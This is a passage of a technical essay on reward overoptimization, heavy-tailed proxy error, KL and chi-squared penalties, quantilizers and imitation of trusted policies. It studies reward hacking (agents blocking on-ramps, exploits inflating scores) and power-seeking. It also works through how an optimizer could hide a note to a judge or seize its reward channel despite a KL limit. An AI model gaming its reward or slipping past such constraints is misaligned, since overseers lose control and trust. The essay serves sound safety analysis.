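|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the average true value rises a little as selection gets stronger, then falls back toward zero, the average for a random output.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when each pattern occurs under threshold conditioning. They assume that error and true value are independent and that true value has a finite mean. As the threshold t rises, the average true value returns to the base's average if:

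- the error is *subexponential*, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does, and
- for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero, so that true value has a much lighter tail than the error.

The average true value instead grows without limit if true value has no upper bound and P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. A normally distributed error meets this condition. An error with an exponential tail meets neither condition, so the theorems don't cover that case.

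The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the selected outputs are on average no better or worse than random ones.

The result also applies to quantilizers, because conditioning on a threshold is quantilizing. A quantilizer with a very small q gains almost nothing when the error is heavy-tailed, but its average error is still at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. In the example, the base average is 2, so the average error at q = 0.01 can't exceed 200, and it is actually about 20.

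### Enormous scores for almost no KL

A KL penalty has no such bound. Suppose that scores above s have base probability s⁻², so that the average score is 2. Move 1/10,000 of the probability onto outputs that score above 10⁸. This raises the average score by at least about 10,000 (about 20,000 in this case). Those outputs had a base probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so their density ratio is 10¹², but the KL divergence is only

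0.0001 × ln(10¹²) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999) ≈ 0.0027 nats

Even with β set to one million, the penalty would be about 2,700 points, far less than the gain. A quantilizer could make this move only if q were 10⁻¹² or less. At q = 0.01, its average score is 20.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a score is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any budget ε, some distribution has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε. They call a score heavy-tailed if e^(as) × P(score > s) goes to infinity as s grows, for every a > 0. They construct this distribution by giving scores above t a total probability of c/t, which raises the average by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows if the score is heavy-tailed. If the score is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average score, and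 the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit approaches zero.

The theorem applies to language models because each token extends the text and the score depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed and errors make the score heavy-tailed, a model can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence and its gain in true value are both close to zero.

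Here exp(s/β) grows faster than any power of s shrinks, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum.

This leaves open what training would do. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would probably both grow, in which case true value might still improve. They worry more about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the score and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average score is large, the way to raise it further with the least KL divergence is to make the exploits more extreme and let quality fall.

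Independent, light-tailed errors are much less of a problem. The weight exp((true value + error)/β) is the product of exp(true value/β) and exp(error/β), so tilting changes the distribution of true value exactly as it would if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that true value grows without limit as β falls to zero if true value has no upper bound and the score has a continuous distribution. Strictly, Z must also be finite at every β, so the tails must be lighter than any exponential.

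### Evidence from reward models

To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings was ambiguous.

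They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is good evidence that the attack in the theorem wouldn't have worked on this reward model, although the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

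Light tails aren't enough, however, if errors depend on true value. In one of the paper's examples, true value is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero otherwise. Although the error averages zero at every level of true value, high scores come far more often from ordinary outputs with large positive errors than from excellent outputs. The paper gives the limit of the average true value as 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, since the selected outputs concentrate near the top of the ordinary range, but the paper's conclusion holds because true value still stops improving.

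A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* expects error and true value to be about equally heavy-tailed. If they were also independent, with the same s⁻² tail, about half of the very high scorers would score high because of error and the other half because of true value, and the average true value would keep rising. The same discussion concludes that almost nothing can be predicted without independence. This seems right unless the error is limited in some other way.

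Designers can remove the heavy tail by capping the score or using ranks, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce another error. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards gets the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one, so it has no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

### How true value rises and falls in practice

*Overoptimization* occurs when a higher score brings a lower true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to represent true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy.

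The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with constants a and b fitted separately for each method, it followed

best-of-N: d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b·ln d)

By these formulas, best-of-N loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the strength of different methods. The decline was weaker with larger proxies. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

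Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because with such noise true value would rise in fixed proportion to the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to proxies that fail on unusual outputs. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect dependent errors, since the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. The founder's judge makes this kind of error too.

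The same curve appears in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to these methods. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments produced no clean law for the amount of preference data, so a designer can't use the curves to predict how much later the peak would come with twice the data.

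### Penalties between KL and a cap

Recent work has looked for a penalty that is stricter than KL on rare outputs but less abrupt than a cap. The main candidate is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average density ratio under the new distribution minus one:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10¹² counts as only 27.6. In the example with scores above 10⁸, the KL divergence is 0.0027 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

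It also limits the damage from errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, reweighting can raise the average error by at most

(standard deviation of the error under the base) × √χ²(Q‖P)

The best distribution under a chi-squared penalty gives each output a density ratio of max(0, r(x) − λ)/β, where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The infrafunction essay recommends this rule to a designer who can bound the root-mean-square error.

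*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best distribution under a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1. The density ratio is proportional to max(0, r(x) − λ) raised to the power 1/(order − 1). Order 2 gives the chi-squared rule. At the two ends of this family, the rule becomes exponential tilting as the order falls to 1 and a quantilizer as the order grows, because the exponent shrinks to zero and leaves a hard cutoff.

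*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for scores between 0 and R, a chi-squared penalty keeps the density ratio below about 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty allows it to approach exp(R/β). With R = 10 and β = 1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

In the main example, the base policy takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare actions are worth 1 and 0, and everything else is worth 0. Suppose the base policy takes each rare action one time in 200. The preference data may then include neither, and the learned score may give 1 to the worthless action and 0 to the good one. For each method, the table uses the setting with the highest true value.

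| Method | Safe action | Worthless rare action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| Exponential tilting, β = 0.22 | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.255 | 98% | 2% | 0.49 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.505 | 99% | 1% | 0.495 |

If the designer lowers β to 0.1, tilting takes the worthless action 60% of the time and does worse than the base. The chi-squared rule takes it 3.5% of the time.

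Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested chi-squared penalties on agents. They require only that score and true value have a positive correlation ρ under the base. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [score gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

A designer who knows ρ can therefore check whether true value has improved without measuring it again. The founder can't use this result. The correlation across the founder's drafts is −0.28. Tilting lowers true value at every β, although rejecting the plain drafts raises it.

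In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, the score was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could go faster. The researchers compared chi-squared and KL penalties, applying each to either the agent's choice of action in each situation or the whole distribution of situations and actions it encounters.

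| Median true reward | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose control (thousands) | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as above |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Choosing the right distribution to penalize mattered more than choosing the divergence. In glucose control, small changes to each insulin dose added up to dangerous glucose levels, which a penalty on single actions didn't account for. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was mostly small, and KL gave the best result in a pandemic simulator. For each method, the researchers picked the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

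The chi-squared bound fails for scores with an s⁻² tail, because their variance is infinite. Limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 2 still bounds the average score in that case, by Hölder's inequality. Zhang and colleagues prove their own guarantee for somewhat lighter tails. They also tested orders 1 to 10 on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after raising its rewards to powers of up to 10 to make them heavy-tailed. Training with KL became unstable, and higher proxy scores no longer reliably led to higher scores from a stronger reward model. Higher orders gave steadier results. The transformation preserved the ranking of the answers, so it wouldn't have affected a quantilizer or best-of-N.

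### How hard to push

The right amount of pressure depends on the size of the error, which designers know only roughly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work this out for best-of-N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with a good reference policy is at most

R × C/N + ε × √N

Here R is the range of the score, C is the reference policy's average density ratio relative to the base, and ε is the root-mean-square error. Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting a good one, but also of getting a badly overrated one. The two terms balance when N is near (R × C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 34 for R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.05. The proposed alternative samples from the chi-squared rule, so β controls the caution and N affects only sampling accuracy. Choosing β well still requires knowing C and ε.

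Sometimes it is best not to optimize the score at all. Reweighting can raise the average score by at most the score's standard deviation times √χ². If the error varies as much as the score does, the possible increase in error is at least as large, so the bound can never guarantee an improvement. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) develops this kind of bound for robots that sample many plans and weight them exponentially by a learned reward. It gives a temperature that the planner can check from its own weights, and a threshold for not searching at all.

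Critics can fairly say that all this is too cautious when errors are mild. Suppose the score has variance 1 and includes an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A designer who keeps a top fraction of outputs will choose very different fractions depending on what they know:

| What the designer knows | Fraction kept | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
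| The error's average size is 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Its root-mean-square size is 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 1.56 |
| It is normal and independent | 0.001, or less if affordable | 3.06 | 3.06 |

The designer who relies on the average size of the errors gives up two-thirds of the value available at q = 0.001. Most of this loss comes from choosing a large q to guard against the worst case. The quantilizer's cap contributes little, since it lowered the average score by only about an eighth in the earlier comparison at equal KL. However, the third designer has to know how errors behave among the top 0.1% of outputs, which is hard to test.

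Experiments with language models suggest that caution often sacrifices little accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared their cautious chi-squared method with best-of-N, using N = 8,192, on three sets of mathematics and science questions with four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made a small language model 5.6% less accurate on school mathematics than giving a single answer, while the chi-squared method made it 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models on that task, best-of-N did about as well or slightly better, raising accuracy by 12.1% against 12.0% and 13.1% against 12.4%. Across all twelve comparisons, the chi-squared method's improvement ranged from about one percentage point below best-of-N's to nearly seven above it, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours the chi-squared method, because Huang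 and colleagues picked the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

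## In what sense this is bounded optimization

Taylor offered quantilizers as a tool for "limited optimization". Measured in bits, the optimization is very limited. But a few bits can have enormous effects, and the bits add up when an agent makes many decisions.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes to measure optimization by how hard the result would be to match by chance. Take the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved. Then

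optimization power = log₂(1/fraction)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the optimisation power is 2 bits.

For a quantilizer, "by chance" naturally means by a draw from the base distribution. At q = 0.01, if no ties straddle the cutoff, every output is in the top 1% and so represents at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of optimization. The average is 8.1 bits, but a draw from the base already averages 1.4, so the quantilizer adds about 6.6. This is also its KL divergence from the base, converted from nats to bits.

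The number of bits of optimization depends on the ranking used. A dazzling draft represents log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits when drafts are ranked by the judge's scores, but zero bits when they are ranked by true value, because every draft is at least as good as it is.

The amount of optimization also depends on the base it is measured against. Yudkowsky points out that you would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Relative to random letters, even the founder's plain drafts represent thousands of bits of optimization, nearly all of which come from the language model. A quantilizer therefore adds a little optimization to a base that may already be a very strong optimizer, and if the base is brilliant at strategy, the quantilizer will be too.

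### Few bits, large effects

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. Success counts as slightly less than one bit of optimization, because the coin would probably have failed to land heads about half the time anyway. The number of bits is the same if the AI vaporizes the coin and then encloses a star in solar collectors to power its search for evidence that the coin survived. Yudkowsky's example of a single bit is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.

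A result that represents many bits of optimization can also have a trivial effect. Another commenter gives the example of printing ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success represents 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can achieve it.

The number of bits measures only progress along the agent's own ranking, while the cap on density ratios also covers other changes. If the base consists of things people ordinarily do about coins, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes the star-enclosing plan at most twice as likely as it is under the base. The quantilizer supplies about one bit, like the AI in the example, but it has to draw its plans from the base.

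The cap applies equally to good effects. If the demonstrators would find a cure for a disease once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. MIRI mentions a variant of Taylor's, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which would keep the agent's impact low in a chosen domain but not necessarily elsewhere.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with short outputs?

One argument against quantilizers starts from the same count of bits. Suppose a maximizer can output only n bits, so it can pick the best of at most 2ⁿ strategies. The argument is that this agent and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ score about equally well, give or take a constant number of bits. It has two halves:

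- **The quantilizer matches the maximizer.** Let the base write computer programs by tossing coins, so that any particular n-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If q is no larger than that, everything in the top fraction q scores at least as well as the best n-bit program.
- **The maximizer matches the quantilizer.** A short program can generate a fixed, random-looking list of strategies from the base. About one entry in 2ⁿ is in the top fraction, so the first one probably appears within a few times 2ⁿ places, and it takes about n bits to name its place.

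Restricting an AI's outputs is an old safety proposal that many researchers consider inadequate. If quantilizing amounts to the same thing, it should be inadequate too.

The equivalence covers only scores, but safety depends on what the base makes likely. Nobody has a reason to trust a base of random programs, because a short program that builds a maximizer might be fairly common in it. With human demonstrators as the base, 6.6 bits are enough to pick one of about 100 things a person might have done.

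The short-output maximizer is safe as well if its code suits a trusted base. Give each action a code of log₂(1/P) bits, so that common actions have short codes. With log₂ 100 bits, the maximizer can choose only actions that the base takes at least one time in 100. Its largest density ratio is then at most 100, and the quantilizer's cost bound applies to it. (If every action is rarer than that, as with long texts, it has nothing to choose from.)

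The constant also matters, because each extra bit doubles the cap. An overhead of 20 bits, less than three typed characters, would raise a cap of 100 to about 100 million. So the argument shows little about quantilizers at the values of q a cautious designer would use.

A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that a designer can't demand a very unlikely result and also insist on fairly likely behaviour. If the demonstrators would succeed at a task one time in a trillion, a quantilizer needs a q of about 10⁻¹², or 40 bits, to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows a trillion times the base's average harm.

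### Bits add up

The introductory essay *explained simply quantilizers* argues that a quantilizer picks from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, so its chance of doing something extreme is tiny. This is reasonable for a single decision if extreme actions are rare enough in the base distribution, but it can fail badly over many decisions.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible positions. Solving it once counts as 3 bits of optimization, and solving it twice counts as 6. The commenter finds it odd that the machine seems more powerful the second time, and suggests dividing by the number of runs. Dividing makes sense for rating the machine, but the total is more relevant to safety because harm can come from a combination of steps.

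An agent that quantilizes each of 100 steps separately at q = 0.01 supplies 664 bits of optimization. The density ratio of its action sequence can reach 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, which makes the cost bound useless. If the agent instead quantilizes once over whole policies at q = 0.01, the density ratio is still at most 100.

Suppose a trader has an independent 1% chance of breaking a risk limit each day, and that breaking it always gives the day's highest score. The firm can survive several such days but would be ruined by 100 in a row. An agent that quantilizes the trader's action each day at q = 0.01 breaks the limit every day and is certain to ruin the firm. The trader would break it 100 days in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the agent instead quantilizes once over 100-day plans, and the days otherwise score the same, it breaks the limit on four or five days about 95% of the time and almost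 never on many more.

This caution greatly lowers the score. If each step's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others, quantilizing every step gives an average total of 267 points over 100 steps. Quantilizing the whole policy gives 26.7, because 6.6 bits must cover all 100 steps instead of each one.

MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Taylor also considered a case where the designer can do better, a series of independent games whose scores and costs add up. The one-step bound then applies to each term of the total cost, so quantilizing every step multiplies the expected total by at most 100, however many steps there are. The designer can therefore get the 267 points with the same cost multiplier as before. The trader's costs don't add up this way because ruin depends on the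 whole run of days.

### Quantilal control

In most real tasks, each action also changes the situation for the next one. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) studies the counterpart of a quantilizer in this setting, which she calls a quantilal policy.

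The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty for being in each state. The designer knows only that it averages at most k under the base policy. Let V(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let V₀(s) be the base policy's share. The quantilal policy maximizes

Σ V(s)·r(s) − k × (largest value of V(s)/V₀(s))

The second term is the most an adversary can take, as in the single-decision game, but with visits to states in place of outputs. The solution is no longer a simple top fraction, because the agent may have to pass through mediocre states to reach good ones.

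Under geometric discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, though unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. Kosoy first showed that one can compute it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The 2018 note extends this to an exact solution, so quantilizing over time is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

The result assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can observe them, that the transition probabilities are known, and that the penalty depends only on the state. If the trader's states record only whether today's limit was broken, a cap of 100 allows the agent to break it every day. If they count consecutive breaches, the trader has a run of 100 breaches on about one day in 10²⁰⁰, and the same cap keeps the agent to less than one such day in 10¹⁹⁸.

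So the designer has to know which parts of the past could matter for harm. That loses some of the appeal of Taylor's original bound, which covers harms nobody has thought of. Recording more of the past helps, but it multiplies the number of states and so increases the computation.

### Changing the goal

We can also test how limited an optimizer is by changing its goal and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) calls a decision rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if reshuffling the values in its goal can switch its choice from the first set to the second.

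The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die to a ghost immediately, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer dies under two of these assignments and survives under the other four. Whenever death has the highest value, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's gives an assignment under which the maximizer survives.

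Their theorem generalizes this count. Suppose that for every version of a goal under which the rule favours set A, there are n reshuffles that make it favour set B, and that these reshuffles never produce the same version twice. Then at least n times as many versions lead the rule to favour B as to favour A. Staying alive and gaining resources keep more outcomes available, so retargetable rules tend to favour them. Turner and Tadepalli call this seeking power.

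The rule doesn't have to maximize anything. They prove the tendency for agents that minimize their utility, that pick the best of k random options, that accept anything above a threshold, that weight options exponentially by utility, and that quantilize. For quantilizers, the proof requires that:

- the base gives every available option the same probability
- the number of options is finite
- B contains n copies of A, meaning versions of A with the outcomes relabelled, and the relabelling leaves the full set of options unchanged.

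A uniform base is very different from a trusted policy. In the Pac-Man example, a uniform base survives two times in three before any optimization. Suppose instead that the base does something ordinary 98% of the time and takes each of two routes to power 1% of the time. There are again six ways to assign three values to the options.

| q | Goals under which power is the likelier choice | Highest chance of choosing power |
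|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 2 of 6 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 4 of 6 | 100% |

No assignment of values makes the quantilizer favour power at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.01 it behaves exactly like a maximizer. The theorem therefore doesn't refute MIRI's claim that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so is very unusual under the base distribution. However, this protection disappears once q is as small as the base probability of seizing them.

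The theorem's count of reshuffled goals also doesn't account for which ones engineers would choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved that anyone will build a power-seeking AI, and they list rules that aren't retargetable among the exceptions. They also expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable. For example, in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the early algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward function they consider. A quantilizer with a large q is similarly hard to redirect, which makes it safer but less useful.

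### Simulating and steering

Some researchers think conditioning and reinforcement learning produce different kinds of model. On this view, reinforcement learning turns a language model into an agent that chooses words to steer the text toward passages raters like, whereas conditioning on a rating trains a simulator, which predicts what people would write if their text earned that rating.

If the founder's judge slightly prefers one style, reinforcement learning with a weak penalty tends to eliminate the others, while conditioning keeps every style that earns the requested mark. The designer can also request a high mark that people regularly reach, which exploits the judge's mistakes less than requesting the highest possible mark would. Even on this view, conditioning has drawbacks, because predicting text for every rating is harder than producing text that rates well, and requesting more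 extreme ratings still exploits the raters more.

One reply is that conditioning on a high enough score has the same problem as KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. If the founder requests a 9, both methods return invented figures. The optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning also reweights the base distribution, so it simulates the base's authors as much as the conditioned distribution does.

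Threshold conditioning and exponential reward tilting have almost identical target distributions when the score is pass/fail and β is small, and they supply nearly the same number of bits. The distributions differ when scores are graded or depend on chance.

The case for simulation is stronger when it is about training. A conditioned model learns from a fixed set of records, including poor attempts, and has few examples to learn from when asked for a score that is rare in those records. Reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, so it can reinforce a rare success that no human record contains, but the model can also lose variety before the penalty has much effect. Raising β helps prevent this but lowers the target's average score.

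With a pass/fail score, both targets preserve the base's relative frequencies among outputs that pass. Engineers can therefore check which problem they have by comparing those outputs. If one answer has displaced others that were equally common in the base, the training process is the cause.

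## Learned imitations of a trusted policy

The cost bound of k/q applies to whatever distribution a quantilizer samples from. If that distribution is a learned imitation of the trusted policy, k includes any harm the imitator added by mistake. A small imitation error can then allow a large chance of disaster, and the usual way of training imitators does little to prevent such errors.

### From imitation error to disaster

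The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster with probability p, and the learned base is within ε of it in total variation. The base then causes a disaster with probability at most p + ε, and the quantilizer can multiply this by up to 1/q:

chance of disaster ≤ (p + ε)/q

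The table shows the effect for p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01.

| Imitation error ε | Most the chance of disaster can be |
|---|---|
| 0 (the trusted policy itself) | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| 10⁻³ | 10% |
| 10⁻² | 100% |

With an error of 10⁻³, someone who saw a single output and had to guess whether it came from the trusted policy or the imitation would be right at most 50.05% of the time. But this error is a thousand times the trusted policy's chance of disaster, so it raises the bound about a thousandfold. To keep most of the original guarantee, ε has to be about as small as p.

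The same reasoning covers harms of different sizes, provided none exceeds an upper limit C. The average harm is then at most (k + ε·C)/q. If a disaster does a million units of harm, k is 1 and q is 0.01, an ε of 10⁻³ raises this bound from 100 units to about 100,000. If harm has no upper limit, a small total variation distance does not bound the average harm.

This is a worst case, in which the whole error consists of extra disasters that score well. Most of an imitator's mistakes are probably harmless, such as a clumsy phrase. But the quantilizer keeps the mistakes that score highly, so the average mistake is a poor guide to the ones it keeps.

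Engineers use fitted models in this way. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), the main planner exponentially tilts a fitted model of past behaviour toward actions with a high estimated utility. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points out that staying close to a learned behaviour model doesn't guarantee safety, because the recorded behaviour may include unsafe states and the new policy may still leave the safe region. Its method assumes the original behaviour never leaves the safe region.

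### The direction of the KL divergence

An imitator usually learns by maximizing the average log probability it gives to the demonstrators' actions. This is the same as minimizing KL(trusted‖base), which averages over the trusted policy's outputs. An output that the trusted policy never produces adds nothing to the sum, however likely the base makes it. Giving probability to that output increases the divergence only by leaving less for the outputs that the trusted policy does produce.

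If the consultants (the trusted policy) never hide a note to the judge, and a model of them (the base) does so once in 10,000 drafts but is otherwise perfect, then KL(trusted‖base) is only 0.0001 nats. KL(base‖trusted) is infinite, because the base sometimes does something the trusted policy never does. Safety depends on KL(new policy‖trusted), which has the same direction as the infinite divergence.

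*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a new policy can diverge widely from the trusted policy even when both have a small KL divergence from the base. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. In the proof, the base and the new policy are identical, and with a small probability ε/2 they take an action that the trusted policy never takes. KL(new policy‖base) is then zero and KL(trusted‖base) is below ε, but KL(new policy‖trusted) is infinite.

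Optimization makes the gap dangerous because it can make a rare forbidden action common with little KL divergence from the base. For example, raising the action's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 requires only 0.37 nats.

A low KL(trusted‖base) gives some protection. If the trusted policy never causes a disaster and this divergence is κ nats, the base causes one with probability at most 1 − e^(−κ), which is about κ when κ is small. So κ can replace ε in the bound. But κ is summed over the whole output, so an error of 0.001 nats per token over 256 tokens adds up to 0.256 nats, which allows a 23% chance of disaster before any selection. Designers also can't determine κ from the training loss, because the loss includes the demonstrators' own unpredictability, and the size of that is unknown.

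*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves performance guarantees for regularizing to a learned copy, under assumptions that include a nearly optimal expert and a minimum probability for actions. The minimum helps to control the KL divergence, but it also means that the copy never fully rules out any action. That is acceptable if a rare mistake slightly reduces reward, but much less acceptable if the mistake is catastrophic.

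### A switch that the records can't rule out

To see whether a sufficiently good imitator would make the gap negligible, Cohen and colleagues study an ideal one, *Solomonoff induction*. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the demonstrators act, gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

In this setting, trusted people choose an agent's first actions. An optimizer then takes over and maximizes a score between 0 and 1, with a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's lifetime. The score is flawed, and getting close to its maximum is assumed to be dangerous in itself. For example, the surest way to earn the maximum reward forever may be to seize control of the system that records the reward.

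Their main theorem shows that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy scores almost as high as possible and has only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Write a modified version that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, and from then on maximizes the score.
2. The modification adds Δ bits, for the code that recognizes E, computes the score and searches for good actions. The modified program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
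3. E has never happened, so both versions fit the records equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. This is true of every program, so when E happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the score-maximizing policy gives it. A complete switch to that policy has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats. (The theorem as printed gives a looser limit of 1.44 × Δ nats.)

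Before E happens, the optimizer can copy the imitator exactly, which uses none of its KL budget.

Suppose the consultants' records contain no brief for a business on the Moon. The rule "write as the consultants do, but hide a note to the judge in any plan for a Moon business" fits the records as well as "write as the consultants do". If the extra clause takes 20 bits to specify, an ideal imitator gives the longer rule about a millionth of the weight of the plain one. An optimizer can make the hidden note nearly certain in a Moon plan with a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator, even if the consultants would never hide a note.

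Sampling from the imitator without optimizing would leave the risk at about one in a million. This fits with Cohen and Hutter's (2025) argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained purely to imitate humans would probably not cause extinction. The theorem concerns the case where another process searches the imitator's predictions for a high score.

### Why more data helps so slowly

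The proof uses only unfamiliar situations, although more records also make the imitator more accurate in familiar ones. Extra data helps mainly because it already contains more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in your life last month with the simplest one in your second month of life.

The improvement is extremely slow. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching a given time step counts as an event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, "step 10¹²" takes hardly more bits to describe than "step 10⁶", though it comes a million times later.

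This result is less alarming for an agent with a limited lifetime, because the simplest future event may be very far away. After a billion steps, the next power of ten is nine billion steps away. But there are many other simple events, and an agent may be able to cause one itself. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the agent's next action being likely to send an email to the White House. They also compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

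Part of Δ is the description of a number that the search uses to determine when a policy is good enough. This number depends on the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history. Cohen and colleagues treat the bound as independent of the amount of data, apart from the complexity of E. By a rough count, though, describing this number could take about 3.3 extra bits for every tenfold increase in the length of the records. The safe KL limit might therefore rise a little faster than they suggest, but still very slowly.

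### What the proof implies for quantilizers

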